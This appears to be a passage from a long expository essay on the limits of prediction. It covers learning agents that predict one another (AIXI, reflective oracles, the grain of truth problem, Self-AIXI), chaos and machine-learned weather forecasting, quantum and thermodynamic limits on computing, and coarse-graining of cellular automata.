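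The extended theory also needs a rule for how much to calculate before choosing a policy. Demski and Garrabrant list this area, which they call logical updatelessness, as an open problem. An agent that chooses after thinking for a second may not yet have worked out that the predictor rewards taking one box, but an agent that thinks for an hour may already have calculated what is in the box.

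## Agents that learn to predict agents like themselves

A program that cooperates by running its opponent, or by proving something about it, needs the opponent's source code. An agent can seldom see that code, so it usually has to predict its opponent from past behaviour. If the opponent is learning too, its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned about the agent. The standard theory of ideal learning doesn't cover this case, because its ideal agent can learn about any computable environment but not about one that contains another agent like itself.

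### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The theory starts from Solomonoff induction, a method that Ray Solomonoff developed from the 1960s onwards for predicting the next symbol in any sequence. It has four steps:

1. List every program that might be producing the sequence, including programs that toss coins.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of its shortest description. Every extra bit halves the weight.
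3. After each new symbol, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Predict the next symbol by averaging the programs' forecasts according to their weights.

Suppose a coin keeps landing heads and only two hypotheses matter, "fair coin" and "always heads". "Always heads" takes five more bits to describe, so "fair coin" starts with 32 times its weight. "Fair coin" gives five heads in a row a probability of 1/32, so after five heads the weights are equal and the forecast for another head is 75 per cent. After ten heads, "always heads" has 32 times the weight of "fair coin" and the forecast is about 98.5 per cent.

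AIXI uses the same kind of list to choose actions. Each hypothesis is now an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. For each action it could take, AIXI considers every series of observations that might follow, assumes it will act as well as possible at every later step, and averages the resulting rewards over all the environments, using their weights. It then takes the action with the highest average.

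*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that AIXI's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the real environment is on its list, even if that environment keeps changing. The list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that never fall. AIXI's predictor is a weighted average of the whole list and has this property too, so it is also on the list. But to choose an action, AIXI must also know which one is worth more. If the estimates for two actions are 0.6 and 0.5 and both may still rise, no program can tell when to stop and pick one. AIXI's behaviour is therefore not on the list, and neither is any environment that contains a second AIXI. Two AIXIs that meet might still predict each other well, but the convergence result doesn't guarantee it.

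### Legg's theorem

A better design can't remove the underlying problem, because no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. The diagonal argument applies again, since a program can run the predictor and always output the symbol that the predictor gave the lower probability, making every forecast wrong.

Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a predictor that eventually stops making mistakes on every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof uses the contrary program, which consists of the predictor's code and a few fixed instructions, say 500 bits' worth. If the predictor's complexity is a million bits, some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,000,500 bits defeats it.

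Predictors of about that complexity exist. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that never stop producing symbols. Writing down *h* takes about *n* bits. To predict symbol number *k*, a predictor that contains *h* runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have produced *k* symbols. It then uses the prediction of the shortest of those *h* programs that fits the sequence so far. Once *k* is large enough, only the programs that never stop produce *k* symbols, and the predictor rules out each wrong one after its first mistake. But no general method can calculate *h*, so the proof doesn't show how to build the predictor.

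An agent that can learn everything up to a certain complexity is therefore about that complex itself, so a rival of the same design is near the limit of what it can learn. The theorem guarantees that the agent will fail to learn some sequence of roughly that complexity, but not that it will fail to learn this rival.

### The grain of truth problem

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about one another while repeating the same game forever. Each player starts with a belief about the others' strategies, updates it after every round and makes the best move according to that belief. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player gives positive probability to what the others really do, the players learn to predict one another. Their play also approaches an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy.

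This theorem's condition, the "grain of truth", is hard to meet because the players choose best replies to their beliefs. A suitable list of strategies must therefore contain the best replies to beliefs about which strategies on that same list the other players are using.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small list of strategies that works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each strategy cooperates up to some round, or forever, but defects permanently once the opponent has defected. The payoffs in each round can be the same as in Anna and Ben's single game. If Anna is sure that Ben will first defect in round 10, she does best to defect from round 9, because she then gets $4 in that round instead of $3, and $1 in round 10 either way. That strategy is on the list, as is a best strategy for any other belief she might have about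 when Ben will defect.

If tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, joins the list, the list no longer contains every best reply. A patient player who has provoked a tit-for-tat opponent does best to keep cooperating through one round of punishment, but no strategy on the list does that. Adding the missing reply changes what the players believe, which changes their best replies again.

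A list of all possible strategies is too long for an agent to give each one a positive probability. A list of all the computable strategies is short enough, but the best reply to a belief that covers all of them is generally not computable.

### Two impossibility results in matching pennies

John Nachbar (1997) and Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) proved that large classes of players can't meet the condition. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) summarise both results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

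Matching pennies, in which Anna wants the coins to match and Ben wants them to differ, shows how Nachbar's argument works. Let Anna's strategy be to show heads first and then copy whatever Ben showed last. Nachbar requires the list of strategies to include simple variations of its members, such as the strategy that always shows the opposite of what Anna's would show. If Ben plays this, the game goes as follows:

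| Round | Anna | Ben | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | tails | Ben |
| 2 | tails | heads | Ben |
| 3 | heads | tails | Ben |
| 4 | tails | heads | Ben |

Anna loses every round to an opponent who merely alternates, though she would win if she had learned to predict him. She can switch to a cleverer strategy, but that strategy has an opposite too. So no deterministic strategy can learn to predict every opponent on such a list and also reply well to all of them. To rule out randomising as a solution, Nachbar adds the condition that for every randomised strategy, the list contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the randomised one would play with at least some minimum probability.

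Foster and Young changed the payoffs by small random amounts. Suppose Anna now gets $1.02 for a match on heads and $1 for a match on tails. If she expects Ben to show heads with probability 0.495, tails is better for her, and if she expects 0.496, heads is better. She is willing to toss a coin only if her belief is exactly 1/2.02. When the amounts come from a continuous range, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so neither player ever randomises. If both could then predict the other's next move, both would expect to win the same round. So the players either fail to predict each other or don't act rationally on their predictions.

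### A class of agents that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues avoided both results with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. They list all the programs that can toss coins and consult one such oracle. Some of these never finish, so their probabilities add up to less than 1, and they use the oracle to assign the rest. The weighted average of the completed list is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list.

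The class contains every computable strategy and also the agents that reply optimally to beliefs about the whole class. These agents can ask the oracle which of two actions is worth more, as in the choice between $20 and $15, without having to decide when their estimates are good enough. If the two actions are worth exactly the same, the oracle may answer at random, and either action will do. Because the class includes these agents, each of them has a grain of truth even when it faces others as powerful as itself.

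Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because the class fails his condition on deterministic strategies. The class includes a strategy that, in round *t*, asks the oracle about the move of program number *t* on the list and then makes the opposite move. If that program is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round *t*.

Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can be any real number, but a program can represent only some real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs. The way it completes the programs that never finish can make heads and tails worth exactly the same.

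### Guesses that settle at no announced time

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist but did not show how to find one. Leike and colleagues later proved that at least one is limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge on the right value, even if there is no way in general to tell how close any guess is.

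The halting problem is a simple example. To guess whether a program will ever finish, an agent can start with "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if it finishes. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right. But while the guess is still "no", nobody knows whether it will change.

The search for the oracle builds larger and larger tables of answers. At stage *k*, a table covers the first *k* questions and gives each answer's probability to the nearest multiple of 2^−*k*. The search runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps and checks whether the table contradicts what they have done so far. If there is no contradiction, the search extends the table to the next question. If no extension works, it goes back and tries another table. It revises each stage only a finite number of times, so every answer eventually settles. At stage 10 there are about 10^30 possible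 tables, although the search may not have to try them all.

### Players who don't know the game

Even with a grain of truth, players may fail to reach an equilibrium if they don't know which game they are playing. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the other always shows heads. The player who wants a match wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always showing heads. The other could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads. Both started out almost certain that any departure from their routine would leave them with no reward forever, so neither tries one and neither learns that the belief is wrong.

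Thompson sampling overcomes the problem by making the agent explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling, the probability that each one's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 in any computable game. The agents may still be wrong about situations that never arise.

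Wyeth and colleagues returned to Kalai and Lehrer's original case, where the players know the game and don't explore on purpose. The 2016 paper had claimed that its class solved this case, but according to Wyeth and colleagues (who include Leike and Taylor), it didn't prove this or construct the players' strategies. The new paper does both. It shows, for example, that players of repeated matching pennies who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. They randomise without intending to, because the oracle may answer at random when heads and tails are worth the same.

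Every result about these players assumes that they all consult the same reflective oracle. Reflective oracles can differ in the outputs they assign to programs that never finish, so players with different oracles may not have each other's strategies on their lists. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for real agents. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

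### Self-AIXI

AIXI predicts its environment but plans its own actions, which means searching through everything it might do later. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues replaced most of this search with prediction in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a second weighted list, of strategies it might be following, and updates it by observing its own actions. For each available action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it predicts it will, and it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Each choice is a small improvement on its predicted behaviour, and the agent can learn from its record of these improvements to predict further ones.

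Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one did better in three test environments and equally well in the other two.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's on two conditions. Self-AIXI's own strategy must be on its list of strategies, and an unusual action must not, on average, lead to situations where its predicted behaviour falls much further short of the best possible. They didn't construct a large list that includes the agent's own strategy. Wyeth and colleagues, and independently Meulemans and colleagues, constructed one using reflective oracles.

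The condition on unusual actions is a real obstacle. Suppose that every morning an agent can receive $4 for staying outside or enter a room where pulling a lever pays $10 and any other action pays nothing. If the agent predicts that it would pull the lever with probability 0.3, it values the room at $3 and stays outside. Once inside, it would see that the lever pays more and pull it, but it never enters, so it never learns this about itself. AIXI would plan both steps and go in. Planning two steps ahead would also be enough here, but not if the lever were behind a second door.

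Catt and colleagues conjectured that their condition holds except for some exotic lists. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this. For any fixed number of planning steps, they constructed an environment and starting weights with which the agent never comes to act as well as its beliefs allow, even though its list contains the true situation. In their positive results, the agent either plans without limit or plans further ahead over time. So self-prediction reduces how much planning the agent needs but doesn't replace planning.

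### Agents that belong to their own hypotheses

Self-AIXI has separate lists of hypotheses about itself and about the world. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have a single list of possible "universes", each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what other agents will do.

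The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. If Anna thinks that Ben's choice has nothing to do with hers, she does better to defect. Now let her believe that Ben runs a program like hers and will make the same choice with probability *c*. Her expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3*c* dollars; defect: *c* + 4(1 − *c*) = 4 − 3*c* dollars.

Cooperating is better if *c* is above 2/3. At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth $2.70, compared with $1.30 for defecting. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because Anna's choice has no effect on Ben's.

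Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses leads to such beliefs. If describing an agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only the first description and a short instruction to use it twice. Universes with similar agents therefore tend to start with more weight. They proved that under Solomonoff's weights, an agent's behaviour always carries some information about its environment. But the amount may be tiny, so the proof doesn't establish that *c* is above 2/3 for any particular pair of agents.

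To put these agents on their own list, Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles and also invented an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that averages over programs that can query an oracle about the predictor's own forecasts. They proved that it exists and that its forecasts converge to the truth in every universe on its list. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign arbitrary probabilities to programs that never finish. But all the agents must start with the same weights, and each can consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, so it must plan approximately and only a limited number of steps ahead.

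With either kind of oracle, the agents eventually come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Twins can cooperate in such an equilibrium. It is a weaker guarantee than a Nash equilibrium, because an agent may be wrong about the consequences of actions it never takes.

### How much data and computing the learning takes

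The theorems do limit an agent's total prediction loss while it learns. With Solomonoff's weights, this loss, measured in bits, is at most about the length of the shortest program that describes the agent's universe. For a one-megabyte program, the limit is about eight million bits, the same loss as guessing eight million fair coin tosses. Meulemans and colleagues show that this bound also holds for universes whose programs consult a reflective oracle.

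The computing time has no such limit. Catt and colleagues list both AIXI and Self-AIXI as impractical, and Leike and colleagues call their results "purely theoretical". The proofs establish that the agents eventually get close to an equilibrium, but not how long this takes. An agent that has to predict its rival by noon can run a limit-computing program until then and use the latest guess, but it can't know how far that guess is from the final answer.

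## Measurement, energy and memory in the physical world

Even an agent that has learned its world's laws perfectly must measure the world's present state before it can simulate what happens next. It can copy a chess program without error because the program consists of bits, but every measurement of a ball's position or the air's temperature has some error. Even an exact simulation based on those measurements will therefore compute a slightly wrong future.

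In a chaotic system, such errors grow exponentially. If they double at a constant rate, the time for which an agent can predict the system is

forecast horizon = error-doubling time × log₂(tolerable error / initial error).

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days, that the starting temperatures are accurate to within 0.1 degrees, and that the forecast is useful until it is wrong by 3.2 degrees. The error can grow 32-fold, which takes five doublings, so the forecast is useful for ten days. Halving the initial error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds about twenty. For a forecast to be useful a year ahead, the initial error would have to be about 10^55 times smaller than the 3.2-degree limit.

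In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that some abilities have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Better instruments and more careful arithmetic can reduce some of the initial error, but not the part that comes from quantum mechanics. Once chaos has amplified that part enough to be visible, nobody can predict the details of the motion.

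Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round disk. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, to about the width of a disk. AI Impacts explains that placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width doesn't help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then makes the ball's velocity less certain, and the motion becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

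This limit can be far above human performance. By the same arithmetic, someone who places the ball to within a millimetre can predict about two bounces, while a predictor with atomic precision can predict about twelve. Good players don't need to predict that far, because they catch the ball on a flipper, see where it is and shoot again before the error has much time to grow.

### How far ahead forecasters can predict the weather

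The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. More recent studies give slightly longer limits. One found that reducing errors in the starting conditions to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In others, two runs of a detailed model that began almost identically stayed more alike than unrelated weather for 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Averaging many forecasts preserves some skill to about 23 days.

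These limits may be harder to extend than the horizon formula suggests, because the formula assumes a constant doubling time. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the large ones. If the first halving of the initial error extends the forecast by two days, the next by one day, the next by half a day, and so on, all the halvings together extend it by less than four days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and it would set a limit that no improvement in measurement could overcome.

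Learned weather models have reopened the question. These are neural networks that learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather and then forecast a few hours or a day at a time, with far less computing than a physical simulation. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, GraphCast, to look for better starting states in hindsight:

1. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere and compared it with the weather that followed.
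2. They calculated how each number in the starting state would have to change to reduce the error.
3. They made a small change in that direction and repeated the process, gradually extending the forecast.

For 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, which they fitted to 32 days of weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. Skill counts as useful when the forecast and actual departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6. The changes to the starting states were about as large as ordinary errors in such records.

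A forecaster can't use this method, because it requires knowing the weather in advance. The adjusted starting states also may not have been closer to the truth, since they might instead compensate for errors in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, another learned model, its error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tested this further by leaving the starting states alone and making small adjustments to GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount, so one can't tell from a better fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the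 gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. These changes to the starting state are better candidates for real corrections, although two models trained on the same records may share some mistakes.

The slow growth of errors in learned models is also suspect. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models usually lack the butterfly effect because their training data leave out small and fast processes. They demonstrated this with a simple system of equations that couples eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, and its errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow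 variables were about seven times worse.

They found the same pattern in Pangu-Weather. The version that moves forward a day at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version, run continuously, gives them for only two. Networks can also run the weather backwards with some skill for 6.5 days, although a physical simulation run backwards quickly breaks down. A more faithful copy of a chaotic system can therefore be worse at predicting its large features when the starting state is imperfect.

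Vonich and Hakim prefer another explanation, that small-scale errors in the real atmosphere may have little effect on large weather patterns. They point out that their long forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the same model. This is better evidence than slow error growth alone, but they had fitted the forecasts to that same weather. The forecasts they fitted to only 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30, but a new forecast started on day 14 from a nearly correct state would be expected to do about as well. The limit is still in dispute, and nobody has shown how to find such starting states in time to use them.

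Learned models develop other problems when they run for longer. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted away from realistic weather and some stopped reproducing the seasons. Forecasts for several weeks ahead work better when they don't try to predict details such as whether it will rain on a particular afternoon. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It did about as well as the physical forecasting system at ECMWF, the European weather centre, and better by several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) reports skill comparable to ECMWF's from a model that learned from 10,000 years of simulated weather and makes each long-range forecast in one step.

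### Quantum states

An agent can't always obtain a system's exact starting quantum state, even if the system isn't chaotic, because no device can copy an unknown quantum state. A two-state particle can be in state 0, state 1 or a superposition, which is a weighted combination of the two. Suppose a device turned 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum processes are linear, meaning they turn a combination of states into the same combination of the results. The device would therefore turn an equal combination of 0 and 1 into an equal combination of 00 and 11. But two separate copies would be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is a different state.

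Measuring the particle doesn't solve the problem, because it gives only 0 or 1 and destroys the superposition. An agent can make as many copies as it likes of a state it knows how to prepare, but not of the states it finds in the world.

Even a known quantum state may be too big to store. Fifty two-state particles have 2^50 possible combinations of 0s and 1s, and an exact description generally needs a number for each combination, about 10^15 in all. At 16 bytes each, these numbers take up 18 million gigabytes. Each additional particle doubles the memory needed, and 300 particles would need far more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Particles that hardly affect one another need much less memory. A computer can also calculate the probability of one outcome with little memory by adding up the ways of reaching it one at a time. The time then grows exponentially, much as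 it did for the Game of Life cell.

A quantum computer avoids this memory requirement. It can represent 50 two-state particles with 50 quantum bits, plus many more to correct errors. Lloyd showed in 1996 that if each particle interacts with only a few others, the number of steps grows moderately rather than exponentially with the number of particles. But the user can't read out the 10^15 numbers. A measurement at the end produces a single string of 50 bits, and the next run may produce a different one. The user can estimate from repeated runs how likely each kind of outcome is, but can't predict which one the real particles will produce.

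### Physical ceilings on computing

Any computer also needs energy. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. A reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle avoid this cost. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, replies that some erasure is unavoidable, because correcting an error means replacing several possible wrong states with one right state.

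Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. An object with total energy *E*, including the energy of its mass, that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold at most

2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter inside a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10^42 bits. The formula assumes that the object's own gravity is weak. It gives the most information that any object of that size and energy could hold, and ordinary objects hold far less.

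Energy also limits speed, because a quantum system needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, and that minimum is shorter if the system has more energy. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. If it occupied a litre, it could store about 10^31 bits. Reaching these figures would require turning all the computer's mass into usable energy and running it at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control such a machine.

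In 2002 Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the universe and found that it can have performed no more than about 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since the Big Bang, or on more bits if gravity can store information too. Aaronson's figure of 2^(10^122) steps for simulating the observable universe on an ordinary computer is far larger, so no computer inside a universe like this one could finish the simulation.

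### The energy needed to simulate the Earth

Vazza combined Landauer's and Bekenstein's formulas to estimate the resources needed to simulate the visible universe or the Earth. The finest detail in his estimates is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. He assumed the computer runs at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the radiation that fills space.

| Target | Information | Energy to record it once |
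|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, finest detail | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 8.9 × 10^101 joules |
| Earth, finest detail | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | about 2.6 × 10^52 joules |
| Earth, less detail | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^28 joules |

Simulating the universe would take about 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe. Each time step of a fully detailed simulation of the Earth would take roughly the energy in the mass of a globular cluster, a dense group of many thousands of stars.

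For the lower-resolution simulation of the Earth, Vazza chose the coarsest detail he considered compatible with observations of high-energy neutrinos passing through the planet. In about two minutes, the Sun radiates enough energy to record that description, so the obstacle is speed. In the published article, Vazza considers a black hole as the fastest possible computer and concludes that even this would be too slow to run the simulation.

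One weakness of these estimates is that Bekenstein's formula gives the most information that could fit inside the Earth, not the amount needed to describe it. The Earth has about 10^50 atoms. Leaving quantum effects aside, recording the position and velocity of every atom to a hundred digits would take about 2 × 10^53 bits, which is billions of billions of times fewer than Vazza's figure for full detail. (He also writes that describing anything heavier than about 25 protons takes more energy than the thing contains, if the computer operates at one degree above absolute zero. This seems to be a slip, because mass cancels out of his formulas and only the radius matters.)

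The more common objection is that Vazza argues against the wrong version of the hypothesis that we live in a simulation. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on his article, and they explain the objection in their post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper made the hypothesis famous, had already called simulating the whole universe at the quantum level infeasible. In his version, the simulation only has to keep its inhabitants from noticing anything wrong, so it can leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic details when somebody looks through a microscope. Vazza answers that keeping many observers' experiences consistent would soon require almost as much computing as simulating a planet. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without proving it.

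The objection may keep Bostrom's hypothesis viable, but it helps a predictor much less. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) distinguishes imitating the universe's laws from reproducing even a part of the universe itself. A simulated Earth with realistic weather can convince its inhabitants even if it rains there on different days from here. A predictor has to get the days right, so it can't invent details that affect them. It can only leave out details that make no difference to its question, and it has to know which those are.

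### Simulating a brain's atoms or its behaviour

The same choice determines what it would take to simulate a person. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail. The last column of the table shows the minimum power each simulation would need at room temperature, according to Landauer's formula, if every operation erased one bit.

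| What the simulation reproduces | Operations per second | Minimum power |
|---|---|---|
| Signals between simplified neurons | 10^18 | 0.003 watts |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10^22 | 29 watts |
| The chemistry of metabolism as well | 10^25 | 29 kilowatts |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2.9 × 10^22 watts |

The largest supercomputers can perform 10^18 operations a second, using tens of megawatts. A simulation that tracked individual molecules would need more than 100,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, unless it ran on a reversible computer. So energy doesn't rule out simulating neurons, but it makes simulating every molecule look hopeless for any civilisation like ours.

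Matching what a brain can do may take less computing than any of these simulations. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. But that software wouldn't have to go through the same states as anyone's brain, so it might solve the same problems as a person without predicting what that person will do.

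Nobody knows how much detail is needed to predict a particular person's behaviour. Heninger and Johnson point out that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions. If chaos makes a neuron's signals depend on small details inside it, no simple model of the neuron will be good enough, and the simulation might have to include proteins or even atoms. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but leave open whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty.

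In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of a fruit fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They took the connections from a map of a real brain and gave all the neurons the same simple rule for firing. Despite this simplification, when they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons take part in feeding. This result concerns how flies in general respond to sugar. The model doesn't contain the momentary state of any living fly, so it can't predict what one will do in the next minute.

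A wiring diagram may not be enough to determine how a brain works. In a 2025 theoretical study, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar found that artificial networks with identical connections often behaved quite differently when their individual neurons had different properties. Recordings from a few neurons were enough to correct most of the difference, so an agent simulating a brain may need to record its activity as well as map its connections.

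If chaos turns atomic noise into human choices, simulating the atoms wouldn't make those choices predictable, because nobody could measure the starting state precisely enough. A simulation of the neurons that replaced the noise with random numbers might give the right odds for each choice, and no finer simulation could do much better. If the brain instead averages the noise out, a good enough model of the neurons could predict the choice itself. In both cases, the useful level of detail is much coarser than atoms, but the agent still has to find out the state of that particular brain and track everything the person sees and hears before choosing.

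## Predicting without running the whole system

An agent that can't simulate a target exactly can often predict something about it. The agent can predict only the target's large-scale behaviour, use a fast approximation, prove that certain things will never happen, reason from the target's goals, or estimate the probability of an outcome. Each method provides less information than an exact simulation would.

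### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that keeps fewer variables. Physicists do this when they describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and ignore the individual molecules. It helps most when the remaining variables follow rules of their own, because an agent can then use those rules to make predictions without simulating the details.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such rules in the 256 elementary cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 90 and Rule 110. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaced each block with a single cell, using a fixed table *P*. A coarse automaton *B* describes the original automaton *A* correctly if, for every starting row,

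*P*(row after *N* steps of *A*) = one step of *B* on *P*(row).

Discarding the details at the start gives the same result as discarding them at the end, so the coarse automaton is exactly right about everything it describes.

Under Rule 146, for example, a cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. The patterns look random, and Wolfram suspects that most automata of this kind are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and made each coarse cell 1 only if all three of its cells were 1. The coarse row then follows Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 a step earlier.

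This works because three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s one step earlier, which can only come from seven, and so on. Three particular cells are therefore all 1 after a million steps only if the 2,000,003 cells centred on them all started as 1, which anyone can check without running the automaton. But if the starting row is random, the chance of finding three 1s at a given place after ten steps is only about one in eight million, so the coarse prediction is nearly always "no", and it gives no information about the rest of the pattern.

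Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 automata. They didn't know whether the other 16, which include Rule 30, have none or need larger blocks. The search is hard because there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible tables for blocks of seven cells. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020) made the search much faster by abandoning a partly completed table as soon as it led to a contradiction. Song and Grochow used this method to systematically search blocks of up to seven cells and found 56 new pairs of original and coarse automata, but the same 16 remained unsolved.

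The figure of 240 overstates how predictable the automata are. It includes the universal Rule 110, but the only easily predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for it is Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. The pattern 01010 can appear under Rule 110 only if it is there at the start. So if a coarse cell is 1 only when its block is 01010, the coarse row is all 0s from the first step on. About half of Song and Grochow's new results are of this type, and predict only that some pattern will never appear.

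*Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006) argues that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. But an automaton may have no coarse version that answers the agent's question. Israeli and Goldenfeld had earlier described an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. An agent can predict the digits quickly, but that doesn't help if it needs the letters.

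### Learned shortcuts

Nobody has found exact coarse rules for the weather, but a neural network can learn approximate ones from past examples. A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and applies the equations for air, heat and moisture in steps of several minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes well over a thousand steps. GraphCast, the learned model that Vonich and Hakim used, takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It uses each prediction as input for the next, and reaches day ten in 40 steps. Training adjusted the network's 37 million internal numbers until its outputs came close to the recorded weather of 1979 to 2017.

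Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that GraphCast makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. It was more accurate than ECMWF's main physical forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. In 2024, Ilan Price and colleagues reported on GenCast, which produces a set of possible forecasts. Each 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one chip, and the set did better than ECMWF's set on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. A physical model takes an hour or a few hours on a supercomputer to make such a forecast, so the learned models give little extra warning. Their speed matters more to an agent that has to compare many possible futures.

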